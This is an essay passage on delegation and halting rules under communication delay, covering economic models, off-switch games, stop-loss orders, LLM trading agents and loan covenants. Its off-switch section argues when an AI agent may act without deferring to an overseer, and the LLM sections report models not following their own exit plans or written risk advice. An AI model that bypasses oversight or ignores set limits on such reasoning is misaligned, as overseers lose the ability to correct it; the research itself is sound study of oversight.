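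Paying the manager to act sooner changes little. In the investment version of the model, a lump sum equal to half his bias would make both sides want the same date. But the money comes out of headquarters' return, and paying that much is never worth it. If the bias is small, the best payment is zero.

### Freedom within limits

Bengt Holmström posed the more general problem in *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984). An overseer who cannot pay the agent according to results gives him a set of permitted decisions, and the agent picks one after seeing the facts. The overseer has to commit to accepting whatever he picks. When the decision is about timing, the permitted range usually has a single limit. A manager biased toward acting late may close the plant at any time up to a final threshold, and one biased toward acting early may launch at any time after an opening threshold. Grenadier and colleagues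 used this as their benchmark and found that, for closures, headquarters gets the same result without any commitment.

Where the edge should lie depends on how likely the overseer thinks each situation is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers an overseer who has no reliable probabilities. She judges a rule by its largest regret, the most she could lose compared with what she would have chosen had she known the facts. Her best rule involves some randomness, but each set of actions she might offer consists of a default and a range of larger actions, with a gap between them. The gap keeps the agent from leaving the default for a small reason. As in the closure model, the agent receives no payments, but here the overseer has to commit to the rule in advance.

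Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, applied this approach to a project that may turn out to be hopeless. In the simplest version, a good project produces successes at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and a bad one never produces any. Both sides see every success. The agent starts with a private estimate of the chance that the project is good, and he values success more, relative to its cost, than the overseer does. Each month without a success lowers his estimate. Each side would want to stop when the estimate fell to

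r / (r + (λ + r)η)

where r is the discount rate and η is that side's ratio of net benefit to cost. Suppose r is 0.1, λ is 1, and η is 1 for the overseer and 3 for the agent. The overseer would stop when the chance of a good project had fallen to 8.3%, and the agent at 2.9%. Starting from an even chance, she would stop after 2.4 years without a success and he would stop after 3.5.

She cannot order him to stop at 8.3%, because she does not know what estimate he started with. Guo found that when the overseer cannot use payments, the best contract is a cutoff on beliefs, which she can put into practice as a moving deadline. The deadline is a rule that anyone can check, and encouraging results extend it. The agent can use his own judgment until it arrives but has no freedom afterward. A pessimistic agent gives up before the deadline, though later than she would wish, while the most optimistic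 agents reach the deadline and have to stop too soon. The overseer commits to the deadline at the start, but she would not want to change it when it arrived.

Neither Grenadier and colleagues nor Guo includes communication delay. In their models, headquarters hears the manager's recommendation as he makes it, and the plant closes at once. Holmström's agent makes a single choice, so the question of delay does not arise.

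A fixed lag would do no harm in the example with dates. The manager knows the right date from the start, so he could send his recommendation early by the length of the lag. Headquarters would learn the truth sooner but could not use it, because its order would not arrive until the manager's preferred date. In the model with X, he cannot do this because nobody knows in advance when X will reach his threshold. The lag does harm there because X can change unpredictably while the messages are travelling.

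### What four days of lag cost

The following example is original arithmetic and does not come from any of these papers. An overseer will tolerate a loss of 10. If her venture is failing, it loses 1 a day on average, with a standard deviation of 1 per square-root day, so after four days the standard deviation is 2. She wants a 95% chance that the loss will still be within 10 when the halt takes effect. She should act when the loss reaches

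trigger = 10 − drift × lag − 1.645 × deviation × √lag

The drift term allows for the loss she expects during the lag. The last term allows for bad luck, since a normally distributed quantity has a 5% chance of exceeding its average by more than 1.645 standard deviations.

If reports and orders take four days in all, the trigger is a loss of 10 − 4 − 3.29, or about 2.7. An on-site agent who can halt in a quarter of a day can wait until the loss reaches 10 − 0.25 − 0.82, or about 8.9.

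The overseer's lower trigger causes many more false stops. Suppose the venture is healthy and gains 0.1 a day on average, with the same standard deviation. The probability that its losses ever reach the trigger is exp(−0.2 × trigger). The overseer's trigger would halt 58% of healthy ventures, and the agent's would halt 17%.

| Lag in days | Trigger | Healthy ventures halted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14% |
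| 0.25 | 8.9 | 17% |
| 1 | 7.4 | 23% |
| 2 | 5.7 | 32% |
| 4 | 2.7 | 58% |
| 6 | 0 | 100% |

With a six-day lag, no trigger gives the overseer the protection she wants, so she should not start the venture. Most of the damage comes from the drift in the failing case. Four days of expected losses use up 4 of the 10 she can tolerate, and the allowance for bad luck uses another 3.3.

The percentages are for a healthy venture that runs forever, so one that ends after a few weeks would face a lower risk. The formula also assumes that losses change smoothly, but a market price can jump past a trigger. And the overseer would have to know how fast a failing venture loses money, which she may only be able to estimate from earlier failures.

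In the closure model, keeping control and giving the manager limited authority work equally well. Communication delay favors limited authority, because headquarters can set the limit in advance but needs timely messages to exercise control. This is an inference from the two calculations, and nobody has proved it within the model of Grenadier and colleagues. It suggests that a distant headquarters should sometimes delegate a closure, if the manager will actually close the plant when he reaches the limit.

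### An agent who is sometimes late

The 17% figure assumes that the agent always halts within a quarter of a day. Suppose instead that he does so nine times in ten, but the tenth time he takes four days because he hopes for a recovery or wants to check the accounts. If the trigger stays at 8.9, the chance of an overrun in a failing venture rises from 5% to about 14%. To restore the 95% protection, the overseer has to lower the trigger to 6.0, which halts 30% of healthy ventures.

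His average delay is still only about 0.6 of a day. If he took exactly that long every time, the trigger could be 8.1 and would halt 20% of healthy ventures. The rest of the increase comes from the overseer not knowing when he will be late, so she has to use a trigger set for his late days even on days when he is prompt.

Local control can remain the better choice even when short delays are frequent. If the agent took four days half the time, the trigger would be 3.4 and would halt 50% of healthy ventures, still fewer than the overseer would halt from four days away. But rare long delays do more damage than frequent short ones. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent takes ten days, during which a failing venture loses another 10 on average. Even if he decided to stop at the start, half of these delays would end in an overrun. That is a 5% chance overall, which uses up the whole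 allowance. The trigger would fall to zero, and the overseer would do better to keep the decision.

A late-biased agent is probably worse than these figures suggest, because his delays are not random. He has the most reason to hesitate when he would lose the most by stopping. An overseer could estimate the delay from records of how long he took to act on earlier triggers, but she would need enough cases to see the rare long delays.

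### Deferring to an overseer who knows less

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a related choice from the agent's side: when a robot should let a person switch it off. The robot can immediately take an action worth U to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for her, but it does not know whether U is positive or negative.

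If the person knows U and always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. She allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones. The gain from waiting, compared with the robot's next best choice, is

min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)}

For example, suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 6 on average, and waiting is worth 8. The difference of 2 is the average harm that the person prevents.

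If she makes mistakes, the robot may do better to act alone. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once she gets more than one answer in five wrong. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, the limit would be one in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of when to switch it off.

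The person in this game may choose badly, but she does not lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, considered what happens when each side sees something that the other does not. In their example, a person wants an assistant program to delete some files. She knows whether her computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant does not. The assistant has code for the job and knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. She does not. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

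| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks before running it, the person learns nothing from being asked. She should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The payoff from legacy code is then either 3 or -1. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses if she has version 1.0 and agrees if she has version 2.0. The average payoff rises to 7/4. If one side could tell the other everything, they would run the code only when it matched her version and average 2.

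Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer if the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and never needs to defer if the agent knows everything relevant that the overseer knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, they found cases where giving the overseer more information makes the best agent defer less often. So better reports to headquarters would not always be a reason for the agent to consult headquarters more.

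Neither game includes lag, so treating lag as missing information is an inference. If headquarters sees a plant only through reports that are four days old and knows nothing else of importance, the manager knows everything headquarters knows and more. Garber and colleagues' result then implies that he could decide alone. But headquarters usually does know something else, such as whether another factory needs the machines, and the file example would then be a closer guide. In that example, the assistant acts alone when the penalty for a mistake is 1 and asks when it is 5.

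Two assumptions limit the comparison. First, asking carries no penalty in either game, but a manager who waits four days for an answer may lose money every day, which strengthens the case for letting him act. Second, the agent and the overseer have the same payoffs in both games. A manager biased toward closing late does not share headquarters' payoffs, and he could use its ignorance as an excuse to keep the plant open.

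## Stop-loss orders on financial markets

A stop-loss order is a client's instruction to a broker to sell a holding if its price falls to a set level. The client is the overseer, and the agent is the broker or the exchange's computer. Unlike the plant manager, this agent has no late bias, because it gains nothing by waiting. It also needs no judgment to see that a price has reached, say, 95. Stop-loss orders still go wrong, for reasons other than vague wording or a reluctant agent.

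### From trigger to sale

Suppose an investor buys a share at 100 and leaves an order to sell with a stop price of 95. Once the share trades at 95 or lower, the broker's system turns the stop into a market order, which is an instruction to sell immediately at the best price available. The stop price determines when the order goes to market, but not what the investor receives. In a busy market, the investor will usually get close to 95, perhaps 94.90. But if bad news comes out overnight and the next trade is at 80, the investor sells at about 80 and loses 20 instead of 5.

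A stop-limit order adds a second price, the lowest that the client will accept. With a stop at 95 and a limit of 94, the trade at 80 still triggers the order, but the broker may then sell only at 94 or better. No buyer is offering that much, so the investor keeps the share. This turns out better for her than selling at 80 if the price recovers, and worse if it keeps falling.

| Trades after 96 | Stop at 95 | Stop at 95, limit 94 |
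|---|---|---|
| 94.90, then lower | Sells at about 94.90 | Sells at about 94.90 |
| 80, then back up to 97 | Sells at about 80 | Sells at about 94 on the way up |
| 80, then down to 40 | Sells at about 80 | Still holds the share at 40 |

The plain stop makes a false stop in the second row, and the stop-limit leads to an overrun in the third.

An overseer can compensate for an agent that is slow to halt by setting the trigger earlier, as in the lag calculation for the failing venture. That does not work against a gap, which is a jump from one price to another with no trades in between. If the price jumps from 96 to 80, even a stop at 95.90 sells at about 80. An investor who cannot afford to sell at 80 needs a different contract, such as a put option, which gives her the right to sell at a fixed price until a set date. Some brokers also offer guaranteed stops. In both cases, someone else agrees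 to take the loss from a jump for a fee.

Even a trigger this simple needs some definitions. In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, defines a stop order as one triggered by a trade. A broker may use a quoted price instead if it tells its clients, and quoted and traded prices can differ widely when few people are trading. The client also has to choose what happens to the order if she sends no further instructions. A day order lapses when the market closes, so she has to renew it every morning. A good-till-cancelled order stays in force, sometimes for months, and can sell her shares after she has forgotten about it.

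### Two mornings in 2015

From September 2011, the Swiss National Bank held the euro at or above 1.20 francs. Anyone who owned euros could place a stop-loss order just below that floor and expect to lose little. On 15 January 2015 the bank abandoned the floor without warning. Buyers of euros disappeared, and within minutes the euro touched about 0.85 francs on the main trading platform for banks, before recovering to around one franc.

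Many retail traders had borrowed most of the money for their positions. Someone who bought euros at 1.20 with a 5% deposit and a stop at 1.19 expected the stop to limit her loss to less than 1% of the position. If the order was filled at 1.00, she lost 17%, more than three times her deposit. The traders, who were the overseers here, lost so much that their agent, the broker, had to bear part of the losses. FXCM, a large currency broker, announced that its clients owed it about $225 million more than their accounts held, and it needed a $300 million loan to stay in business.

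The second failure came on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015*, a research note by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, reports 1,278 automatic trading pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of investments that trades like a single share. Two of the largest track the S&P 500 index and own nearly the same shares. That morning, one fell at most about 8% below its previous close, while the other briefly fell about 26%.

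An owner of the second fund with a stop 10% below Friday's close could have sold near the bottom, though the shares inside the fund had lost much less. For a few minutes, the fund's price was a very poor guide to what her holding was worth. The master at Cowes had a similar problem with warm bales, but he could open the hatches and wait, whereas a market order executes immediately.

That November, the New York Stock Exchange announced that it would no longer accept stop orders or good-till-cancelled orders, and the change took effect in February 2016. The exchange said that many retail investors did not fully understand the risks of stop orders. Investors could still use a trigger through their brokers, who could watch prices themselves and send a market order when the trigger was met.

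### Does stopping pay?

A stop-loss can work exactly as intended on every occasion and still leave an investor poorer. Kathryn Kaminski and Andrew Lo, in *When Do Stop-Loss Rules Stop Losses?* (2014), compared an investor who holds shares throughout with one who moves into a safe asset after her losses pass a limit, and returns after a sufficiently good period. If returns follow a random walk, past returns reveal nothing about future ones. The rule then changes her average return by

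−p × π

where p is the share of time she spends out of the market and π is the average extra return on shares over the safe asset. If shares earn an extra 0.5% a month and the rule keeps her out a fifth of the time, it reduces her return by 0.1% a month, or about 1.2% a year. No choice of threshold turns this into a gain, because a share that has just fallen 10% has the same prospects as any other. She takes less risk, but she could also do that by owning fewer shares from the start.

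The rule can raise her return if there is momentum, meaning that losses tend to follow losses. Kaminski and Lo analyzed a case where each month's return depends partly on the previous month's, and found that a stop-loss can then add value when the correlation between successive returns is at least as large as the Sharpe ratio, which is π divided by the standard deviation of returns. If π is 0.5% and the standard deviation is 4%, the correlation must be at least 0.125. If returns tend to reverse, the rule does worse than in a random walk, because the investor sells after the fall and misses the rebound, as the owner of the exchange-traded fund did.

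An earlier version of the paper tested stop-loss rules on American shares from 1950 to 2004, with long-term government bonds as the safe asset. Some rules earned 0.5 to 1 percentage point a month more than shares while the investor was out of the market. This evidence is limited because it applies to certain rules in one country's history, and part of the gain came from how bonds happened to perform while shares were falling.

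The result is about average returns, but overseers have other reasons to want a stop. An investor who would lose her house after a 30% fall can sensibly give up 1.2% a year to make such a fall less likely. A stop also has a benefit that Kaminski and Lo's formula leaves out: if a fund suspects its traders of holding losing positions too long, a stop takes the decision to exit away from them.

### Stops at the same price

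Carol Osler, an economist then at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied nearly ten thousand orders that customers had left with a large currency-dealing bank in 1999 and 2000. Take-profit orders, which sell after a rise or buy after a fall, tended to cluster exactly at round numbers. Stop-loss orders tended to cluster just beyond them, with sell orders slightly below the round number and buy orders slightly above it.

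In *Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (2005), Osler found that exchange rates moved unusually fast when they reached levels where stop-loss orders cluster. The effect was larger and lasted longer than at levels where take-profit orders cluster. This makes sense because a take-profit order sells into a rising price and slows it down, while a stop-loss order sells into a falling price and pushes it towards the next stop. Osler called the result a price cascade. She inferred it from where stops usually sit, just past round numbers, and did not observe particular stops being triggered, but it is hard to think of another reason why rates would speed up there.

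A futures exchange can see the stops in its own order book, so it can interrupt a cascade that no single holder of a stop could interrupt. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had a rule that paused trading if the next stop orders were about to push the price too far. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered within the hour. According to the joint report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the rule stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. Buyers came back during the pause, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed.

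### When a language model writes the stop

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now place trades. An investor may let such a program choose its own stop, so that the agent writes its own trigger, but the agent may not act on what it wrote.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes Alpha Arena, a contest Nof1 ran in October and November 2025 that gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies with borrowed money. Every two or three minutes, each model received market prices and the state of its account, and returned a decision. To open a position, it had to give an exit plan with a profit target, a stop-loss and a condition that would invalidate the plan. In one trade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought bitcoin with a target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. It reviewed the position 443 times over almost sixteen hours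 and held it each time, until the price crossed the target and an automatic order closed the trade.

Models had more trouble when they had to interpret the plan themselves. In one trial, GPT-5 wrote a plan that depended on an "EMA20 reclaim", a price's return above its recent average, and later was unsure how to apply the phrase. A smaller Qwen model, not the one in the contest, bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take a 0.5% profit at 4,477.47, although the correct price was about 4,486. The model noticed the error, hesitated and kept the position. These examples involve a chart signal and a profit target, so they do not show that a model would ignore a stop price. But the contestants had no record of their past decisions and had to work from the text of the plan, much like an officer who cannot reach the author of a written order.

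A numerical rule did not always help. When Nof1 limited a test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to three consecutive hold decisions, the model issued a command to revise its trading plan and then went back to holding.

Most contestants did badly. ForkLog gave final balances of $4,208 for Grok 4 and $4,126 for GPT-5, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reported that the six models made money on only 25% to 30% of their trades. Those balances are weak evidence about stops, because fees, borrowing and poorly chosen trades could all have caused the losses. All six models are also a year old, though ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported in May that models in trading contests still mostly lost money.

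Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable figure in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, where four trading agents kept 97.5% of losses within the limits declared when each position opened. The researchers work for Hygentra, which sells the agents. They analysed 2,627 positions between February and August 2026, about 82% of them simulated against live prices and the rest real orders.

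The 97.5% is the share of the money lost that fell within the declared limits, not a share of the trades. If a position has a 1% stop and loses 2%, half of that loss counts as within the limit, so agents that always lost twice their limit would still score 50%. Depending on the agent, between 1.7% and 12.5% of losing positions overshot the stop by more than a small tolerance. Most of these overshoots were minor, and only 1.5% of losing trades lost more than one and a half times the declared amount.

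The language model chose the asset, the direction, the stop and the target, and a separate program carried out the exits. From 13 to 25 August that program could not execute stops because someone had switched the function off during a system migration. Bitcoin rose by more than 7% on two separate days in that period. When the program resumed, it recorded overdue stops at their declared prices, so the losses on those trades would look limited even if the market had moved well past the stops. The evidence therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that ordinary software can usually execute a stop that a language model has set. Because most positions were simulated, it is much weaker evidence of the price a real order would get in a falling market.

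The stops did not make the agents profitable, which fits Kaminski and Lo's result. The agent with the worst record lost an average of 0.043% per trade. Naja and colleagues calculated that this agent would still have lost 0.023% per trade if every losing trade had closed exactly at its stop.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, examined the code of seven academic trading systems and found none that enforced a stop-loss in code separate from the language model. In one system, the stop-loss was only a field that the model filled in on its report. Another had a stop-loss strategy that the rest of the program never called. A third project's paper described a stop-loss that was missing from the released code.

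Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built a stop-loss outside the model for an agent that bets on future events. They cite an earlier contest in which six models each lost between 16% and 31% of $10,000 in 57 days. Those models often didn't follow written advice about risk, and stayed within only the limits that the software enforced. Their agent made a 15.9% return when they replayed old decisions, but this doesn't show that the stop-loss works, because in the replay they held positions until the event was decided.

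### Four hundred agents with a 3% stop

Wang and Saxena also simulated what happens when many agents trade the same share. They first showed three language models a series of market situations and recorded how often each sold. GPT-5.6 Luna never sold because of a price change alone. When the price had just fallen 6% and its position was already losing money, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases, as if it had an unwritten stop-loss. All three usually sold everything after an unconfirmed headline about an accounting investigation.

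Such judgments could depend on odd details of wording, which would not affect a price trigger. Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in 96% of cases after reading a 2013 hoax about an attack on the White House, edited to say "the President" instead of naming Barack Obama. With the name restored, it sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies identified the hoax.

The simulated market lasts an hour and contains one stock, worth $100 a share. Ordinary investors buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. Each agent manages 300 shares and decides once every four minutes. Wang and Saxena added one of three shocks: the false headline, a large seller who pushes the price down by 2.6%, or a much larger one who pushes it down by 9.2%. When 400 agents also had a stop-loss that sold at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks.

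A rough calculation from the simulation's settings shows how this can happen. Together the agents own 120,000 shares, the same number that the smaller seller sells over ten minutes. Ordinary investors will buy shares at his rate, 200 a second, once the price is $2.50 below the share's value. Each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004 at first, and by up to five times as much as the market becomes more volatile. Even at the initial rate, the price would fall by $48 if the agents sold all their shares almost at once, before buyers could respond.

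If only one investor had a stop, selling 300 shares at $97 would have been harmless. The instruction becomes dangerous when many agents share it, and none of them can tell from its own account how many others do. Real investors buy at different prices, so their 3% stops would be more spread out than in a simulation where everyone starts near $100. But Osler's customers chose their stops independently and still placed them at the same prices.

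Wang and Saxena tried a different fallback at the same threshold, in which an agent that had lost 3% stopped trading and kept its shares. The larger seller's 9.2% fall then got no deeper, whereas 400 DeepSeek agents with no limits had deepened it to 17.3%. This fallback was less effective against the false headline because agents sold on the news before they had lost anything, and 6% of those runs still ended in a crash.

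They also tested a rule that froze all the agents' orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall within one minute. It worked against all three shocks, but it also caused 0.6 false stops per calm hour with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 with Gemini agents, which traded more. A less sensitive threshold reduced these to 0.2 and 1.5. The 3% stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze whatever the threshold, and with those orders in place, the larger seller caused a collapse in every run.

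The trading pause that American exchanges use for shares of large companies performed worse, and never started in 300 runs with the false headline. The exchange compares the current price with its average over the previous five minutes. The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the average fell along with the price. The condition is precise, but it measures how fast the price falls, so a steady fall may not trigger it.

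Shortening each agent's delay also made matters worse. When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the larger seller's crash deepened from 17.3% to 35.9%. A single agent that halts sooner limits its own loss, but here the agents sold faster than buyers arrived. Spreading the decisions out helped. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, the headline caused a crash in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%, but it still caused one in 97% of runs with 600 agents.

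The case for halting instead of selling depends partly on how the simulation works. In the main tests, the share is always worth $100, so the price recovers and anyone who holds on does well. Kaminski and Lo would expect a stop-loss to lose money in such a market. Wang and Saxena also ran a version in which the share's value fell by 8%. The agents without limits pushed the price well below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. But the value fell no further in that test. An investor who is halted at 3% in a company heading for bankruptcy still owns her shares as they become worthless, like the owner with a stop-limit order at 40.

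She may therefore still want an order that sells. In a cascade, the first to sell get the best prices, so everyone has a reason to set a tighter stop. A broker or exchange is better placed to limit the damage because it can see how many orders share a trigger. Rules already require American brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits, and European firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once. However, cancelling everything would also remove any stop-loss orders the firm has waiting at an exchange.

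## Loan covenants and material adverse effect clauses

A bank that lends to a company oversees an agent, the borrower, that has the bank's money and runs the business from day to day. In the loan agreement, the borrower usually makes promises, called financial covenants, to keep certain accounting ratios within set limits. A breach lets the lender decide what happens next, unlike a stop-loss, where the broker sells when the share price reaches the set level. Agreements to buy a whole company contain a much vaguer clause that lets the buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect". Equally careful lawyers write both kinds of clause, so the choice between numbers and vague words is probably deliberate.

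### A breach at the end of June

Suppose a company owes $300 million and has promised to keep its debt below four times its earnings over the past four quarters. It has been earning $25 million a quarter. On 1 January it loses its largest customer, and earnings drop to $10 million a quarter.

| Date | Earnings over four quarters | Debt divided by earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | $100 million | 3.0 |
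| 31 March | $85 million | 3.5 |
| 30 June | $70 million | 4.3 |

The company breaches the covenant at the end of June. If its accountants need six weeks to prepare the figures, the lender finds out in mid-August, more than seven months after the customer left. Most of the delay comes from adding up four quarters of earnings. In January, the debt was already 7.5 times annual earnings at the new rate. But the averaging also prevents a breach when a company has one bad quarter and then recovers, because its ratio would stay at 3.5.

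A breach entitles the lender to refuse further loans, demand the whole debt at once and seize the collateral (Griffin, Nini and Smith, *Losing Control?*, 2023). The company does not have $300 million available, so it has to negotiate. The lender might excuse the breach for a fee, raise the interest rate, or insist that the company sell a factory and repay part of the loan. When the restaurant chain Chart House failed to meet two of its required ratios in 2003, its lenders waived the breach, and the chain postponed remodelling its restaurants during the talks.

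Borrowers must report a breach immediately, according to *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008), but many calculate their ratios only once a quarter. Between reports, both sides take silence to mean that the borrower may carry on. A borrower that expects a breach can shorten the delay by telling the lender early. Orion Group Holdings went to its lead bank in the first quarter of 2019 because it feared a breach, and had an amended agreement by May. After a breach, some lenders ask for monthly or even weekly reports.

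### Contingent control

In *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton explained why a contract might shift control in this way. In their model, an owner with no money of her own borrows to start a firm. She values running it for reasons other than money, so she may want to continue when closing would be better. The lender cares only about money and may want to close the firm when continuing would be better. Both can see how the business is doing, but in court they can prove only a signal, such as a profit figure, that usually matches its true state.

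Here is an invented example, in millions of dollars. Good and bad states are equally likely, and all the cash goes to the lender.

| State | Choice | Cash | Value to the owner of staying in business | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Continue | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Good | Close | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Bad | Continue | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Bad | Close | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A lender with permanent control would always close the firm. That wastes 20 in the good state, and the owner has no money to pay him to wait. If the owner has permanent control, she can threaten to continue in the bad state until the lender pays her to close. The firm then closes, but if she bargains hard, he keeps little more than 40. He would then receive about 65 on average across the two states, so he will not lend her 90.

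Now suppose that control passes to the lender only when the signal is bad, and that the signal is right nine times in ten. The lender averages 92.5, which is enough for him to make the loan. The total averages 109, compared with 100 if the lender always had control. The lender still recovers his 90 on average as long as the signal is right at least 80% of the time.

Borrowers prepare the accounts that produce the signal, so they can influence it. Accounting researchers have found that managers choose accounting methods that make a breach less likely. This is a milder version of the problem with Hentsch, who may have encouraged the retreat that gave him his authority. Outside auditors limit borrowers' influence, and lenders often write their own definitions of earnings and debt.

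### How often borrowers breach

Chava and Roberts studied American loans made between 1994 and 2005 that required the borrower to maintain a minimum net worth or current ratio (short-term assets divided by short-term debts). Of the companies with a current-ratio covenant, 37% breached it at some point, as did 31% of those with a net-worth covenant. Lenders typically set the limit only about one standard deviation from the borrower's starting value.

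To find out what a breach causes, Chava and Roberts compared companses just on either side of the limit. A company with a net worth of $1.05 billion should be much like one with $0.95 billion, except that a $1 billion minimum gives the lender power over the poorer one. They found that a breach reduced investment by about 1% of the company's capital per quarter, or 13% of what it had been investing. In the current-ratio group, average investment fell much more, from 8.6% of capital to 5.1%. Most of that larger fall probably reflects weak business, since these companies were struggling anyway.

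Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012), in *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, found that between 10% and 20% of American non-financial companies reported a covenant breach each year from 1996 to 2008. After a breach, companies made fewer acquisitions, paid less to shareholders, reduced their debt and replaced their chief executives more often. Their operating results and share prices then improved. Nini and colleagues conclude that lenders' interventions made the average company more valuable. Some of these companies might have recovered without help, because a company that breaches a covenant is often near its low point.

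Lenders later became more tolerant. Griffin and colleagues found that the share of public companies reporting a breach in a year peaked at 18% in 2001 and was about 5% from 2012 to 2019. They counted a breach as a false alarm if the lender waived it, and as a correct alarm if the lender demanded something substantial, such as repayment or a higher interest rate. More than half of breaches were false alarms. To count missed cases, they looked for companies that went bankrupt within a year without having breached.

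By these measures, covenants in the late 1990s caught over 70% of distressed borrowers and tripped about 5% of healthy ones. By 2019 those figures had fallen to about 50% and under 0.5%. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 in every 1,000 borrowers are in distress. The older covenants would catch 28 of them and raise 48 false alarms, while the newer ones would catch 20 and raise about 5. Lenders would have gained from the change only if missing one distressed borrower cost them less than about five false alarms.

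Missed cases cost lenders money. Griffin and colleagues found that lenders recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of their money from bankrupt companies that had never breached a covenant than from those that had. But their definition of a missed case is narrow because it leaves out companies that struggled for years and survived. They also treat a waived breach as useless, although the lender may have learned something by looking into it.

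False alarms do much less harm with a covenant than with a stop-loss order, because the lender can look into a breach and let the borrower carry on. This requires a lender who can respond. Griffin and colleagues attribute much of the loosening of covenants to larger borrowers and more dispersed lenders, for whom renegotiation is more expensive. The same reasoning applies to a distant overseer. If her agent has to halt at the tripwire and wait for her decision, every false alarm keeps it idle for at least the round trip of the messages. That is a reason to set the trigger later, but the risk of further losses during the communication delay is a reason to set it earlier. Which matters more depends on how much the agent loses by waiting.

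The pandemic tested covenants by hitting many companies at once. In *CovenantAI*, Saunders, Steffen and Verhoff (2025) trained a language model to find breaches in company filings and sort them by how they ended. In their data, which run to 2022, the breach rate rose to nearly 20% during the pandemic. But breaches still not resolved by a waiver or amendment after two quarters had fallen to about 1% by the end of the period. The exact figures depend on the method, and the researchers found that their data only moderately matched older datasets on the quarter of each breach. Still, lenders clearly did not all demand their money back when many companies breached covenants at once, whereas stop-loss orders would have sold automatically.

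Lenders and borrowers also amend covenants before anyone breaches them. Luneva (2025), in *Explaining Debt Covenant Amendments*, gives three reasons: the contracts leave out a great deal, the parties later learn useful information that they could not have written into the contract, and changing the terms is cheap. The first two reasons also apply to an agent that has lost contact with its overseer, but the agent cannot easily amend its instructions.

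### Akorn and Fresenius

In April 2017 the German healthcare company Fresenius Kabi agreed to buy Akorn, an American maker of generic drugs, for $4.75 billion (Mintz, *Delaware Court Finds "Material Adverse Effect" Allows Buyer to Terminate Merger Agreement*, 2018). Regulators usually have to approve the purchase of a large company before the buyer can take over, so the old managers keep running the business after the buyer has committed to pay for it.

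Akorn's results collapsed within months. New competitors appeared for its most important products, and it lost a major contract. In 2017 its revenue fell by 25% from the year before, and its operating income fell by 105%, from a profit to a loss. Fresenius gave notice in April 2018 that it was withdrawing, and Akorn sued to make it complete the purchase.

The agreement allowed Fresenius to withdraw after a material adverse effect, but did not define "material" with a number. Akorn bore the risk of problems specific to its own business, while Fresenius bore the risk of harm from general conditions in the industry or the economy, unless they hurt Akorn disproportionately.

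Vice Chancellor Travis Laster relied on earlier cases for the meaning of "material". In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), the Delaware Court of Chancery, applying New York law, had asked whether an event substantially threatened the target's overall earning power for a long time. It thought a buyer making a lasting investment should not be able to back out of the deal over a short-term dip in earnings. In *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008), the court added that one would expect the relevant period to be "measured in years rather than months".

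Laster found that Akorn's decline met this test because it had already lasted a full year, showed no sign of ending, and had causes mostly specific to Akorn. He also found that Akorn had breached its promises about regulatory compliance. Its laboratory records were so unreliable that he estimated fixing them would cost about $900 million, including the cost of delays to new products. That was 21% of the $4.3 billion at which the deal valued Akorn's shares. He considered this material but declined to make 20%, or any other percentage, a general threshold.

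Buyers had lost both of the earlier cases.

| Case | Fall in earnings | Could the buyer withdraw? |
|---|---|---|
| *IBP v. Tyson* (2001) | 64% in one quarter | No |
| *Hexion v. Huntsman* (2008) | 7% to 11% forecast for the year | No |
| *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) | 105% over a year | Yes |

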